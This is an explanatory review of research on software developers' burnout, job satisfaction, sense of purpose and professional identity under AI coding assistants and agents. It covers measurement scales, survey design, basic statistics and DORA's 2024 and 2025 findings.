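# Developer wellbeing, job satisfaction and sense of purpose under generative AI tools: what is known and how to study it

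## AI coding tools and what wellbeing at work means

Generative AI coding tools are programs that write, explain and change software in response to instructions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and code to produce more of both. Developers, people whose paid work is mainly making software, were among the first to use these tools heavily at work, and most research since then has been about whether the tools make them faster. Wellbeing is a separate topic that covers whether developers like their jobs, how they feel during the day, whether the work wears them out and whether it still seems worth doing.

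### The working day, with and without AI

Before AI tools, a developer fixing a fault in a hotel booking system, for example, would read the complaint, search the code for the cause, look up a half-remembered command on the web, write a correction by hand and test it. A colleague would then review the change before it went live. Meetings, messages and other people's questions took up much of the remaining time.

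An AI assistant leaves that routine mostly in place. It suggests the next few lines as the developer types, or answers questions in a chat window, and the developer decides what to keep. A coding agent takes over the routine. The developer describes the fault, and the agent searches the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It returns a finished set of changes, sometimes hundreds of lines long. The developer's remaining work is supervisory, which means directing the tool, judging its output and correcting it. The two kinds of tool are not always easy to tell apart. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, lists predictive text, chat, an agent mode that runs in the background, and a "collaborative" mode for broad, coordinated changes to code. The collaborative mode could count as either an assistant or an agent.

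Coding agents are now in common use. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of professional developers used them at work at least weekly between May and July 2026. JetBrains sells such tools, though it weighted its sample of more than 15,000 to resemble developers worldwide. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, gives a much lower figure of 66% of AI users. Part of the gap probably comes from who answered, since Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. The closest figure for assistants is also from Stack Overflow's survey, in which 63% of AI users used chatbots.

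### What wellbeing covers

Job satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how good their job is. *Towards a Theory of Software Developer Job Satisfaction and Perceived Productivity*, by Storey, Zimmermann and colleagues, adopted a definition from organisational psychology: an internal state that people express by evaluating the job, through feeling, thought or both, "with some degree of favor or disfavor". *An Actionable Framework for Understanding and Improving Developer Experience* (2022) quotes this definition. Combining feeling and thought causes problems in practice, because someone can conclude from the pay, hours and colleagues that a job is good and still dread going to work. Most satisfaction questionnaires measure what people think of their job more than how they feel about it.

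*On the Unhappiness of Software Developers* (Graziotin and Wang, 2017) defines emotions in terms of affect, which is how pleasant and how activated a person feels at a given moment. An emotion is a bounded episode of affect about something in particular, such as anger at a broken test. A mood lasts longer and isn't obviously about anything in particular.

Burnout is lasting exhaustion from work, together with cynicism towards it and a feeling of being ineffective. Meaningful work is work that the person doing it finds worthwhile, and it is the part of a "sense of purpose" that researchers can measure. Work can be meaningful even when it is miserable, such as repairing a hospital's records system at three in the morning. Professional identity is a person's idea of what makes them a developer, and a good one. Developers judge their work by this idea and feel proud or slightly fraudulent as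 a result, so it affects wellbeing but is not itself a form of it.

These aspects of wellbeing can change in different directions in the same person. Ruth, an invented developer, has looked after a payroll system for nine years. Every spring she used to type in new tax rules for eleven countries. Now an agent makes the changes and Ruth checks them, which is less boring but more tiring, because any change could hide a small mistake in somebody's wages. If the tiredness lasts for months and she stops caring whether the wages are right, she is heading for burnout. For now she does care, and the work seems as worthwhile as ever. But she feels less proud when a colleague admires a neat piece of code, because she did not write it. If a researcher asked her only to rate her job out of ten, she might well give the same seven as last year, and the researcher would report that the agent had made no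 difference.

### Two theories of why work strains or motivates people

Most studies of developers and AI that use a theory of wellbeing draw on one of two theories. One is the job demands and resources model. In this model, demands such as deadlines, interruptions and close checking take effort and cause strain. Resources such as a supportive manager, control over one's schedule and time to learn help people cope and grow. Strain arises when demands exceed resources for long enough, and it usually ends in exhaustion. Resources soften the effect of demands and also motivate people in their own right.

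*At What Cost?* (Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool as a resource when it takes routine coding off a developer's hands and as an amplifier of demands when the developer must review, evaluate and correct its output. Ruth's agent does both in the same afternoon. The job demands-resources model therefore doesn't predict whether AI in general improves or worsens wellbeing, so researchers need to measure both demands and resources to see which grew.

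Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people do well and work willingly when three needs are met: autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (feeling effective at something difficult) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Autonomy is compatible with teamwork and rules, since a developer who agrees with a rule can follow it freely. A company that orders its staff to use agents may reduce autonomy even if the agents are excellent. Competence could rise or fall, since an agent lets developers build things that were previously out of reach but may also leave them unsure whose skill built those things. Relatedness suffers if developers ask a chatbot the questions they used to ask colleagues.

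Job demands-resources theory adapts to any workplace because almost anything can count as a demand or a resource. But this also lets a researcher make it fit almost any result by relabelling a feature of the job. Self-determination theory specifies three needs, so it is easier to test and easier to show to be incomplete. Neither theory has an obvious place for Ruth's tired conscientiousness about other people's wages, because it concerns the meaning of her work.

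### Developers' happiness before generative AI

Researchers had studied how developers feel on a large scale for years before AI tools arrived. For example, *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, analysed 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers about what made their workdays good or typical.

Graziotin and Wang give the most detailed account of developers' bad days. With two co-authors, they emailed a random sample of developers who had been publicly active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. About 7% took part, and 1,318 people completed the whole questionnaire. Respondents rated how often they had experienced various pleasant and unpleasant feelings in the previous four weeks, which gave a total score between −24 (completely negative) and +24 (completely positive). The average was 9.05, at about the 65th percentile of the scale's published norms. Graziotin and Wang concluded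 that developers were "a slightly happy population". Age, income and company size showed no relationship with the score.

They also asked, in an open question, what made people unhappy while developing software, and sorted the answers into 219 causes. Being stuck on a problem came first, with 186 mentions, followed by time pressure (152) and bad code (107). Feeling inadequate to the work had 63 mentions, and dull or repetitive tasks had 60. Causes outside the developer outnumbered internal ones by about four to one. Some of that may reflect people's tendency to blame circumstances, and the sample was 94% male and included students, so the list of causes is more useful than the exact proportions. An AI tool can plausibly get a developer unstuck and take over dull tasks, but it can also bring tighter deadlines. The people who complained of bad code nearly always meant code that somebody else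 had written, which is relevant now that developers spend so much of their time reading code they did not write.

Unhappiness had consequences for employers too. When developers in *Unhappy Developers* (2017) described the effects of being unhappy, about 40% of their mentions concerned lower productivity and performance. They also mentioned loss of motivation, quitting, shortcuts that led to poor code, and effects on their mental health.

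Storey and colleagues surveyed developers at one large software company about their satisfaction. According to the blog post *Dead Last* (2021), developers ranked a good manager as the factor that mattered most to them, ahead of feeling productive, rewards, team culture and having their skills well used. Training in engineering tools was among the five that mattered least. The researchers also analysed which factors were statistically associated with high satisfaction, and the results were different. DX's *The Bi-Directional Relationship Between Developer Satisfaction and Productivity*, a summary by a company that sells productivity measurement, lists doing impactful work, feeling important and a good work culture, with feeling productive also playing a part. The factors developers rank highly are not necessarily those that distinguish satisfied developers from dissatisfied ones, and the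 same difference arises in studies of AI.

*What Predicts Software Developers' Productivity?* (2019) surveyed 622 developers at three companies and found that the strongest correlates of self-rated productivity were non-technical, including enthusiasm for the job and peers' support for new ideas.

### Whether research on AI tools has neglected wellbeing

Guizani and colleagues argue that research on AI tools has neglected developers' wellbeing. Studies measure how fast developers finish, whether the code is correct and whether people intend to keep using the tool, but only a handful theorise or measure burnout, stress or work–life balance. They think this omission is dangerous because when earlier workplace technology made people more productive, employers often raised the standard instead of letting the work get easier. They describe work with AI tools as getting "faster, but lonelier".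 The labour of checking AI output goes uncounted, developers must keep relearning their tools, and juniors lose the conversations through which they used to learn.

*At What Cost?* is a position paper with no new data, so its arguments are reasons to look for harm, not evidence of it. Some of the evidence it cites is also dated, such as a trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools from early 2025 cut developers' productivity by 19%.

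The claim that research has neglected developers' wellbeing under AI tools is about half right. It rests largely on *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2025), a review of 39 studies published up to December 2024. The reviewers sorted the studies by SPACE, a framework that divides productivity into satisfaction and wellbeing, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Satisfaction was one of the most frequently studied dimensions. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the same review but states that wellbeing "has received almost no empirical attention" in AI-assisted development. Both can be true because SPACE treats satisfaction and wellbeing as one dimension, so it can include studies that measured whether developers were content but not whether they were exhausted.

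In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use AI coding tools, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. They found that most of the surveys were short-term and that none analysed work with agents.

Recent studies have begun to close the gap. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2025) surveyed 442 developers and linked AI adoption to higher job demands and, through them, to more burnout. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), frequent users reported modest gains in satisfaction and wellbeing. Both results can hold because wellbeing has several components, which can change in different directions.

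### Some statistical terms

A correlation is a tendency for two quantities to rise and fall together, expressed as a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. *Are Happy Developers more Productive?* (2013) reports positive correlations between developers' feelings and their self-assessed productivity, which could mean that happy people get more done or that getting things done makes people happy. Storey and colleagues theorize that the influence runs both ways. That may well be true, but a correlation alone doesn't show the direction of influence. DX Treats the fact that each factor helps to predict the other as further support for the theory, although a single survey would show this even if all the influence ran in one direction.

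Confounding occurs when a third factor produces an association between two others. Suppose the developers who use agents most are also the happiest. If well-run companies both buy good tools and treat their staff decently, the agents may have contributed nothing to that happiness. To address confounding, researchers can compare people in similar companies, which accounts only for the confounders they measured, or decide at random who gets the tool.

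The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was 6.76 in Graziotin and Wang's sample. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average, between roughly 2 and 16. A population that is slightly happy on average therefore still includes many unhappy people.

A sample of full-time employees in Portugal averaged 4.41 on the same happiness scale, 4.64 points below the developers. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation across the two groups, about 7.3, gives a standardised effect size of 0.64, which can be compared with results from other scales. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The developers' advantage is smaller, about 0.3, when they are compared with a sample of employees in the Chinese power industry, who averaged 6.66. Country and language are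 obvious confounders in both comparisons.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. Significance depends heavily on the number of people studied. With 15,000 developers in each of two groups, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations is significant, though on Graziotin and Wang's scale it is only a fifth of a point and nobody would notice it. With 25 in each group, even a difference of half a standard deviation is not significant.

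## Choosing what to measure and which questions to ask

A researcher who wants to know whether coding agents are good for developers must first decide which part of wellbeing the agents might change. A single rating out of ten could miss what the agent changed for Ruth, the payroll developer, while separate questions about tiredness, pride and worthwhile work would show it. But every extra question takes time, and people give up on long questionnaires.

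In *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, Graziotin, Lenberg and colleagues (2020) recommend looking for an established scale before writing new questions. A scale is a set of questions or statements (items) whose answers combine into a score. Psychologists test a scale by checking, among other things, whether its items measure the same thing and whether people get similar scores when they answer again soon afterwards. Software researchers often reword a tested scale, and Graziotin and colleagues warn that the old test results no longer apply to the new wording. They count one of their own early studies among the field's mistakes. It measured programmers' emotions with a tested scale but their productivity with a single untested question, because participants had to answer every ten minutes. Two replications also measured productivity this way.

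### Burnout

An estimated 88% of scientific papers on burnout use the Maslach Burnout Inventory, according to a figure cited in *Shortening of the Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)* (Hadžibajramović, Schaufeli and De Witte, 2022). Developers would take the General Survey, the version for occupations outside teaching and human services such as nursing. Respondents rate 16 statements from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). The publisher Mind Garden's page, *Maslach Burnout Inventory™ (MBI)*, gives "I doubt the significance of my work" as a sample statement and says the survey takes 10 to 15 minutes.

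It is also expensive. Mind Garden charges $2.75 per use for the minimum order of 50 and $1.51 for an order of 500, so a survey of 500 developers costs about $755. Mind Garden counts a use each time someone opens the survey and can see the items, and researchers may not post the items on the open web. These terms make the inventory awkward for surveys that recruit through a public link. *BurnRiSc* (2026), which proposes a way to screen open-source contributors for burnout, points to an alternative, the free Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, which averages exhaustion and disengagement into one score.

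The Maslach inventory gives separate scores for exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy (feeling effective at work), and its publisher advises against combining them. No score marks the point at which a person counts as burned out. Earlier manuals had cut-offs, but these only split a reference population into thirds and labelled the top third "high". The publisher removed them in 2016, so any percentage of "burned-out" developers based on them means very little.

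Christina Maslach and Michael Leiter, who helped develop the inventory, now sort people into profiles. On the General Survey, someone who averages above 2.90 for exhaustion but no more than 2.86 for cynicism is "overextended". Ruth, who is tired but still conscientious, would probably fit that profile if her tiredness lasted. A lighter workload might help her, but it might do nothing for a developer with high cynicism and low exhaustion, whose profile is "disengaged".

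Ribeiro (2025), in *Understanding the relationships between the perceptions of burnout and instability*, tested a translation of the Maslach items on 411 Portuguese-speaking software engineers in late 2019. Answers to the items within each part were highly consistent, with reliabilities between 0.86 and 0.91 (a statistic explained below). The answers fitted the three-part structure only moderately well, and one measure of fit narrowly missed its recommended limit. *Work Design and Job Rotation in Software Engineering* (2019) used a Portuguese questionnaire that included the General Survey and had been tested earlier on 77 software engineers, a small number for checking several scales at once.

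In Ribeiro's data, exhaustion and cynicism rose with perceived instability in teams, technology and tasks. Efficacy was only weakly related to unstable teams and technology, and unrelated to unstable tasks. Results like this contribute to a dispute about what burnout is. Hadžibajramović and colleagues report the argument that low efficacy is a consequence of burnout rather than part of it, and the criticism that the Maslach inventory leaves out difficulty thinking clearly.

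The Burnout Assessment Tool was designed to address those criticisms. Its 23 core items cover exhaustion, mental distance from the job, trouble concentrating, and trouble controlling emotions. Respondents rate each item from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the average is a single burnout score. Schaufeli, De Witte and Desart (2020), in *User Manual*, say it takes about five minutes and advise leaving the word "burnout" off the questionnaire and using a neutral title such as "work experience survey". Hadžibajramović and colleagues cut the tool to 12 items, three for each area, using samples of 1,500 workers each from the Netherlands and Flanders. The short version worked in the same way for men and women, for older and younger people, and in both countries. *Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)*, a study of 3,103 people in Brazil and Portugal, describes the tool as freely available. These samples were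 of workers in general, so the Maslach inventory has better evidence for developers.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Mind Garden sells the Maslach inventory, and Wilmar Schaufeli helped write both questionnaires but now promotes the newer one. The dispute still matters for research on AI. If an agent lets developers finish more work but also exhausts them, the Maslach inventory would show higher exhaustion and higher efficacy, while the Burnout Assessment Tool would show only the exhaustion. Researchers who use the newer tool should therefore add a question about feeling effective. They should also interpret its concentration items carefully, since someone who switches between three agents all day may struggle to concentrate without being burned out.

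The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory is narrower, with 19 questions about exhaustion in general (six), from work (seven) and from clients (six). NFA, Denmark's national research centre for the working environment, prints them all in *Copenhagen Burnout Inventory (English version) used in the PUMA study*, which is free to download. Each answer is scored from 0 to 100, and the result is the average. The full questionnaire takes about five minutes, according to *Copenhagen Burnout inventory (CBI)* from OUSHI, a health institute at a Czech university. The client questions suit people like the nurses and social workers in the original Danish study, and most developers could skip them. The seven work questions are a good choice when a study is only about exhaustion, but they don't measure whether developers have stopped caring about their work.

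### What DORA's four questions cover

Many developers will have seen burnout questions in DORA's annual survey rather than in any of these scales. In its 2025 questionnaire, DORA asked to what extent people had experienced four things in the previous three months.

"Felt burned out from your work" mostly concerns exhaustion, and Duke Health (2023) includes almost the same words in a five-item scale of emotional exhaustion. But people have different ideas of burnout, so one developer may use the phrase after a bad week and another only after a breakdown.

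The item "Felt indifferent or cynical towards your work" covers cynicism, but it combines two feelings that don't always occur together. A developer who is bitter about the company's new AI policy may be far from indifferent.

The item "Felt ineffective in your work" covers the loss of efficacy, but it also overlaps with productivity, which DORA measures separately. If agents help people finish more, answers to this item may improve even when nobody is less tired.

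The statement "Your feelings about work negatively affected your life outside of work" describes harm that spreads beyond the job. Duke Health counts a similar statement as emotional exhaustion. Such harm could equally result from burnout, and a developer could report it because of a quarrel with a manager.

Two of the four questions are close to exhaustion, and the other two cover cynicism and inefficacy. That is wide coverage for so few questions, but the average can hide a change. Suppose answers run from 1 to 5, with higher scores being worse, and before using an agent a developer gives 2 for burned out, 2 for cynical, 3 for ineffective and 1 for effects on life outside work. Afterwards the answers are 3, 2, 1 and 2. The average is 2.0 both times, although the developer is now more tired, is more affected outside work and feels much more effective. Anyone using these questions should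 report the four answers separately as well as any average.

DORA has also changed the wording of its burnout questions. In an older questionnaire, people rated their agreement with present-tense statements, including "I feel exhausted". DORA had dropped that item by the time of its report on generative AI, and the 2025 version covered a three-month period instead of the present. A difference in burnout figures between two years could come from the new wording as easily as from AI.

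### Satisfaction, emotions, meaning and identity

One question is often enough to measure job satisfaction, because job satisfaction is an overall judgement. DORA has used "Taking everything into consideration, how do you feel about your job as a whole?", with seven possible answers from extremely satisfied to extremely dissatisfied. It takes a few seconds to answer and costs nothing. The list of questions behind DORA's 2025 analysis has no such item, so burnout and productivity have to stand in for it there, and they are poor substitutes. In *A Model for Understanding and Reducing Developer Burnout*, Trinkenreich, Stol and Steinmacher (2023) found among 3,281 people at the software company Globant that more satisfied developers tended to report less burnout, but many could still be both satisfied and exhausted.

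The Scale of Positive and Negative Experience (SPANE) measures emotions by asking people how often, from 1 to 5, they had six pleasant feelings, such as happy and contented, and six unpleasant ones, such as sad and angry. The score is the pleasant total minus the unpleasant total. The scale is free and takes a minute or two. Graziotin and Wang used it before generative AI arrived, so a new study can compare its average with theirs. SPANE is not specific to work, so a bereavement would lower the score as much as a bad job.

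Researchers usually measure meaningful work with the Work and Meaning Inventory, by the psychologists Michael Steger, Bryan Dik and Ryan Duffy. People rate its ten statements from absolutely untrue to absolutely true, which takes about two minutes, and it is free for research. Four statements are about finding the work meaningful, three about whether it helps people understand themselves and the world, and three about whether it benefits others. DORA's 2025 survey had seven statements on meaningful work, which match the first two groups. Ruth, who worries about other people's wages, would probably score highest on the missing three. A developer whose agent has taken over the interesting parts of a hospital system might likewise lose personal growth but still feel that the system matters, and DORA's seven statements would measure the lost growth but miss that feeling.

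Professional identity is the hardest to measure. Researchers often adapt a six-statement scale by Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth, originally about belonging to an organisation, by replacing the organisation with a profession. A typical statement is that criticism of the group feels like a personal insult. The scale is short and free, but it measures how strongly people identify as developers, not what they think a developer is. Someone who believes that real developers write their own code could score as high as someone who believes that real developers solve customers' problems, even though an AI agent threatens only the first person's identity. The adapted wording also needs to be tested on developers.

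In 2025, DORA measured identity indirectly, with seven words and phrases about pride and five statements about owning one's code. The pride items concern how people feel in general, not specifically about their work. The ownership items include "The code I write is MY code", which is ambiguous for anyone who uses an agent. A developer who writes ten lines a week by hand could agree completely and feel no ownership of the thousands of lines the agent wrote.

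Graziotin and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews to find such problems before a survey goes out. A few people from the intended group think aloud as they answer, and the interviewer asks what they took a phrase to mean. Interviews with half a dozen developers who use agents would probably reveal the problem with "the code I write". A pilot with at least 30 people can then identify items that are useless for telling people apart because everybody gives the same answer.

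### Asking about now and asking about change

All the scales above measure a person's present or recent state. Many AI surveys instead use perceived-change questions, such as DORA's question about how AI has affected people's productivity in the last three months, with answers from "extremely decreased" to "extremely increased". These questions are popular because a single survey seems to reveal the effect of AI directly.

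To say whether AI has made work better, a developer has to imagine the job as it would be today without AI, which nobody can observe. In practice people probably remember the job they had before, when they were younger and may also have had a different manager. Their standards for what counts as tiring may have shifted as well. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, the developers whom AI tools had slowed down believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Similar errors would be harder to detect in reports of exhaustion or purpose, which, unlike speed, people can't check against a clock.

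Answers may also reflect how much somebody likes the tool. Feng and colleagues measured attitude to AI separately, using agreement with the statement "I feel positive about AI usage". Measuring it separately is sensible because a person can enjoy a tool that wears them out, but one broad statement cannot distinguish enjoying the tool from approving of the company's AI plans.

Meem and Johnson (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of AI-Assisted Tools on Software Practitioner Well-Being*, used both kinds of question in a preliminary survey of 41 people. When asked how using AI tools had changed their mental health, 53% reported no change, 33% an improvement and 14% a decline. When asked about their current state, 44% said they were occasionally worn out and 19% reported frequent or constant burnout. The first result seems mildly encouraging and the second worrying, but they don't conflict,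 because some people may have been burned out already or may blame something else. Meem and Johnson wrote their own questions, so we can't tell whether 19% is high for developers.

A poor question about the present state is "How stressed are you by having to check AI code?" It assumes that the person checks AI code and finds it stressful, and it doesn't specify a time period. A better question is "In the past four weeks, how often did you feel worn out at the end of the working day?", with answers from never to always. This question doesn't mention AI, so the researcher can compare people who use agents heavily with people who do not.

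"Has AI made your work better?" is a poor perceived-change question. "AI" could mean anything from autocomplete to a team of agents, "better" could mean faster or more enjoyable, and a yes-or-no format doesn't let people answer "worse". An improved version is "Compared with the three months before you began using coding agents, is your work now more tiring, less tiring or about the same?", with a "cannot say" option. Answers still depend on memory, but everyone is recalling the same kind of thing. Such a question is useful when no earlier measurement exists or when the researcher wants to know what people believe about AI, but it cannot show that those beliefs are right.

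The period a question asks about needs to match the event under study. If a company introduced agents six weeks ago, a question about the last three months covers work from both before and after the change.

### Reliability and how it hides effects

Graziotin and colleagues model an observed score as a true score plus random error. A respondent who misreads an item or slept badly the night before adds error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. It runs from 0, when scores are all error, to 1, when there is no error.

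The most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly the items in a scale correlate with one another. If the scale has k items with similar spread, and r is the average correlation between them, then

alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For four items with an average correlation of 0.40, the numerator is 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 and the denominator is 1 + 3 × 0.40 = 2.2, so alpha is 1.6/2.2 = 0.73. Researchers usually accept values above about 0.70. Adding items with the same average correlation raises alpha because random errors partly cancel out. Eight such items would reach 0.84, and two only 0.57.

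Researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha for a single satisfaction question, because alpha is based on correlations between items. They can instead estimate reliability by asking the same people again a week or two later and correlating the two sets of answers. This works only if their jobs have not changed in between.

A scale can have a high alpha without being good, since four ways of saying "I am tired" would correlate strongly but miss cynicism. DORA's burnout items deliberately cover different things, so a modest alpha would not mean they are bad, though it would be another reason to examine each one separately.

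Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker, an effect called attenuation. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between the burden of checking AI code and exhaustion is 0.50, and the two scales have reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.80. The square root of 0.73 × 0.80 is about 0.76, so the observed correlation will be around 0.38. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a researcher would need about 52 developers, compared with about 29 if both scales were perfectly reliable.

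Random measurement error also shrinks the effects found in experiments. If an AI agent lowers true exhaustion by 0.30 standard deviations, a scale with a reliability of 0.73 will show a fall of about 0.26, and a single item with a reliability of 0.40 will show only 0.19. A small study that uses one rough question and finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that no effect exists. Only random error causes this shrinkage. If a bad mood makes a person answer more negatively on two scales, the correlation between them will be too high.

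Measurement error is a bigger problem for individual scores. With a reliability of 0.73, the 95% margin of error around one person's score is about one standard deviation either way, which covers most of the range between a fairly cheerful developer and a fairly miserable one. Scales this short are meant for comparing groups and are too imprecise for a manager to use to decide who is burning out.

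### A short question set

The set below has 39 items and would take eight or nine minutes at the pace Schaufeli and colleagues give for the Burnout Assessment Tool. The questions about AI come last so that thinking about AI does not affect the other answers.

| Question or scale | Why include it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| DORA's single job satisfaction question | Gives an overall judgement in a few seconds | The people who are exhausted but still like their jobs, and those who are rested but do not |
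| Burnout Assessment Tool, 12 items | Free, and covers exhaustion and distance from the job separately | The main evidence of harm |
| "Felt ineffective in your work", from DORA, reported separately | The Burnout Assessment Tool has no item on efficacy, which AI could raise or lower | Any sign that developers feel more capable while tiring, or the reverse |
| SPANE, 12 items | Allows comparison with developers before generative AI | That comparison, and the pleasant feelings that burnout scales ignore |
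| Work and Meaning Inventory, all 10 items | Covers both personal meaning and benefit to others | The sense of purpose, which satisfaction does not measure |
| "In the past four weeks, how often did you feel proud of work you delivered?" | Comes closer to Ruth's loss than a scale of belonging to a profession | Early signs of a change in professional identity |
| "On how many of your last five working days did you give a whole task to a coding agent?" | Separates heavy users from light ones | Any way to connect the other answers to agents |
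| The "more tiring, less tiring or about the same" question, with space for a reason | Records what people themselves put down to agents | Explanations the researcher had not thought of |

The pride and agent-use questions are new, so they need cognitive interviews and a pilot before anyone relies on them. If the survey has to be shorter, SPANE should be cut first. It accounts for nearly a third of the items, and its scores can be compared only roughly with those of earlier developers, because Graziotin and Wang's sample was mostly male. The Work and Meaning Inventory should stay, because without it researchers cannot tell whether developers still find their work worth doing.

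## Finding out which tasks AI takes over and which work feels valuable

A study of purpose has to ask about tasks as well as tools, because AI tools change how much of the week developers spend on each task, and developers like some tasks much more than others. If a survey asked Ruth, the payroll developer, only about her agent, she could praise it sincerely, and the survey wouldn't show whether she missed her old job.

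Researchers also have to ask separately how enjoyable and how valuable each task is, since a developer might enjoy tuning code that no customer will notice.

### More satisfaction, less valuable work

The best-known finding on this subject is a puzzling one from the *2024 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, for which DORA surveyed nearly 3,000 people early that year. DORA scored each person's AI adoption using seven answers about their reliance on AI, one about reliance in general and six about tasks such as writing code and tests. It then estimated how much each outcome would differ if a person's score were 25% higher.

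| Outcome | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Flow (deep focus during development) | +2.6% |
| Job satisfaction | +2.2% |
| Productivity | +2.1% |
| Time spent on toil | +0.4% |
| Burnout | −0.6% |
| Time spent on valuable work | −2.6% |

People who relied more on AI were more focused and more satisfied, but spent less of their time on work they considered valuable. DORA had expected them to spend more, since a common argument for AI is that it frees people for better work. In DORA's questionnaire, respondents estimated what percentage of their time over the last three months had gone to work they considered valuable. They answered a separate question about toil, meaning repetitive manual work with limited long-term value.

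The differences are small. For someone who regards 24 hours of a 40-hour week as valuable, a fall of 2.6% is about 37 minutes a week, or about an hour if the figure means percentage points. *How gen AI affects the value of development work* (Storer, 2024) lists "less burnout" among its findings, while the main DORA report describes burnout as unchanged. The estimate is −0.6%, so "unchanged" is the better description.

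This was also a one-time survey. DORA adjusted for differences between respondents that it thought might distort the results, but it acknowledges that it didn't follow people over time or run an experiment. Only 29% of respondents were developers by job title. Another 23% were managers, whose valuable work may have little to do with code.

### Explanations for the 2024 result

DORA's explanation, which it calls the vacuum hypothesis, is that AI helps people finish valuable work sooner, leaving extra time, so valuable work takes up a smaller share of their week. To explain why satisfaction rose anyway, DORA turned to its 11 interviews, in which people tended to judge how meaningful their work was by its effect on others. One described the sense of achievement in delivering something that customers use. If the value lies in the finished product, a developer can spend less time on it and be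 just as satisfied.

How well the hypothesis fits DORA's results depends on what fills the time AI saves. Suppose a 40-hour week contains 20 hours of valuable work, 10 of toil and 10 of neither, and AI saves two of the valuable hours. If toil fills those hours, its share of the week rises from 25% to 30%, but DORA found almost no change in toil. If the developer goes home two hours early, the share of valuable work falls from 50% to 47% and the share of toil rises to 26%. If work that is neither valuable nor toil fills the hours, valuable work falls to 45% and toil stays at 25%, which fits DORA's results best.

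Meetings probably belong to that third kind of work. DORA counts meetings and bureaucracy as toil when it explains the result, but its survey question defined toil as repetitive and manual, so a developer could reasonably leave a planning meeting out of both percentages.

DX's newsletter describes the same mechanism as DORA, more bluntly, but has a different idea of what developers value. People mostly use AI for coding, which developers like, so AI shortens the best part of the week without reducing meetings and administration. The saved time is a gain for developers who value having built something, but those who value the building itself lose something, and some developers do describe a loss of craft.

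A rival explanation is that the work stayed the same and people's judgement of it changed. Storer interviewed ten development professionals in September 2024 and found five kinds of value in their answers: the work's effect on the world, recognition for doing it, pay, the worth of the skill, and enjoyment. AI may increase the work's effect by speeding up delivery, and reduce recognition by making it unclear who deserves the credit. A developer who spends the same ten hours on a feature but feels that the AI did most of it might stop counting those hours as valuable. DORA's question would record this as a fall in time spent on valuable work.

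Causation could also run the other way, with people in dull jobs turning to AI to get through them. That would explain the fall in valuable work but not the higher satisfaction, which would need a separate cause, such as better-run companies adopting AI earlier.

Memory is another possible source of error. Derek DeBellis, DORA's lead researcher, advises measuring time as close to the present as possible, on the same day or "right now", according to DX's notes on a podcast interview. Few people could accurately recall how they divided their time over the last three months, and systematic errors in recall could create an association where none exists. Time seems to pass quickly when people are absorbed, so if AI helps developers concentrate, they may underestimate how long they spent on the work they value.

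The vacuum hypothesis is the simplest of these explanations, but DORA proposed it after seeing the results and had no data on what filled the extra time. To test it, a researcher would need to know how long people spent on each task and how much they valued it, both before and after they started using AI.

### What changed in 2025

A year later, the result for valuable work had reversed. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025, and those with higher AI adoption reported spending more of their time on valuable work. Burnout and friction were about the same at all levels of adoption. Friction covers unnecessary manual work, unexpected obstacles and a general lack of smoothness.

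DORA also found that people with higher AI adoption reported more pride, and suggests that this is because they spent more time on valuable work. Their answers to the statements about meaningful work were no different from those of people with lower adoption. DORA estimated a 21% probability that AI reduces developers' feeling that their code is their own.

All of these associations are small. DORA plots its main outcomes on a scale that ends at 0.20 standard deviations, and Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget that the year's improvements were real but not huge.

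DORA attributes the reversal to better tools and to developers learning to hand over tedious work and keep the problem-solving. It attributes the flat burnout result largely to workplace culture, and some interviewees added that managers now expected more from them. One described shorter deadlines because stakeholders assumed that AI would speed everything up. Friction may have moved from writing code by hand to rewording prompts and checking code that looks correct but isn't.

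Adaptation is plausible, but DORA changed its measures at the same time.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | Reliance on AI in general and for six tasks | Reliance on AI, trust in its output, and how often people use it when they face a problem |
| Valuable work | Share of time on work people consider valuable | Share of time on work people feel is valuable and worthwhile |
| Burnout | Four statements about the present | The same four experiences over the last three months |
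| Drudgery | Share of time spent on toil | How far friction hindered work |
| Job satisfaction | One question | Not among the outcomes |
| Unit of the results | Percentage difference for 25% higher adoption | Standard deviations for one standard deviation higher adoption |

The new adoption score matters most, because it includes trust. A developer who uses AI for everything because their company insists on it, but trusts none of its output, would have scored high on adoption in 2024 and only moderately in 2025. If such developers also spend their days on work they consider worthless, their lower scores would make the association between adoption and valuable work more positive, even if nobody's job had changed. Trust may also result from good experiences. Someone whom AI has freed for better work has reason to trust it, and would then score higher on adoption.

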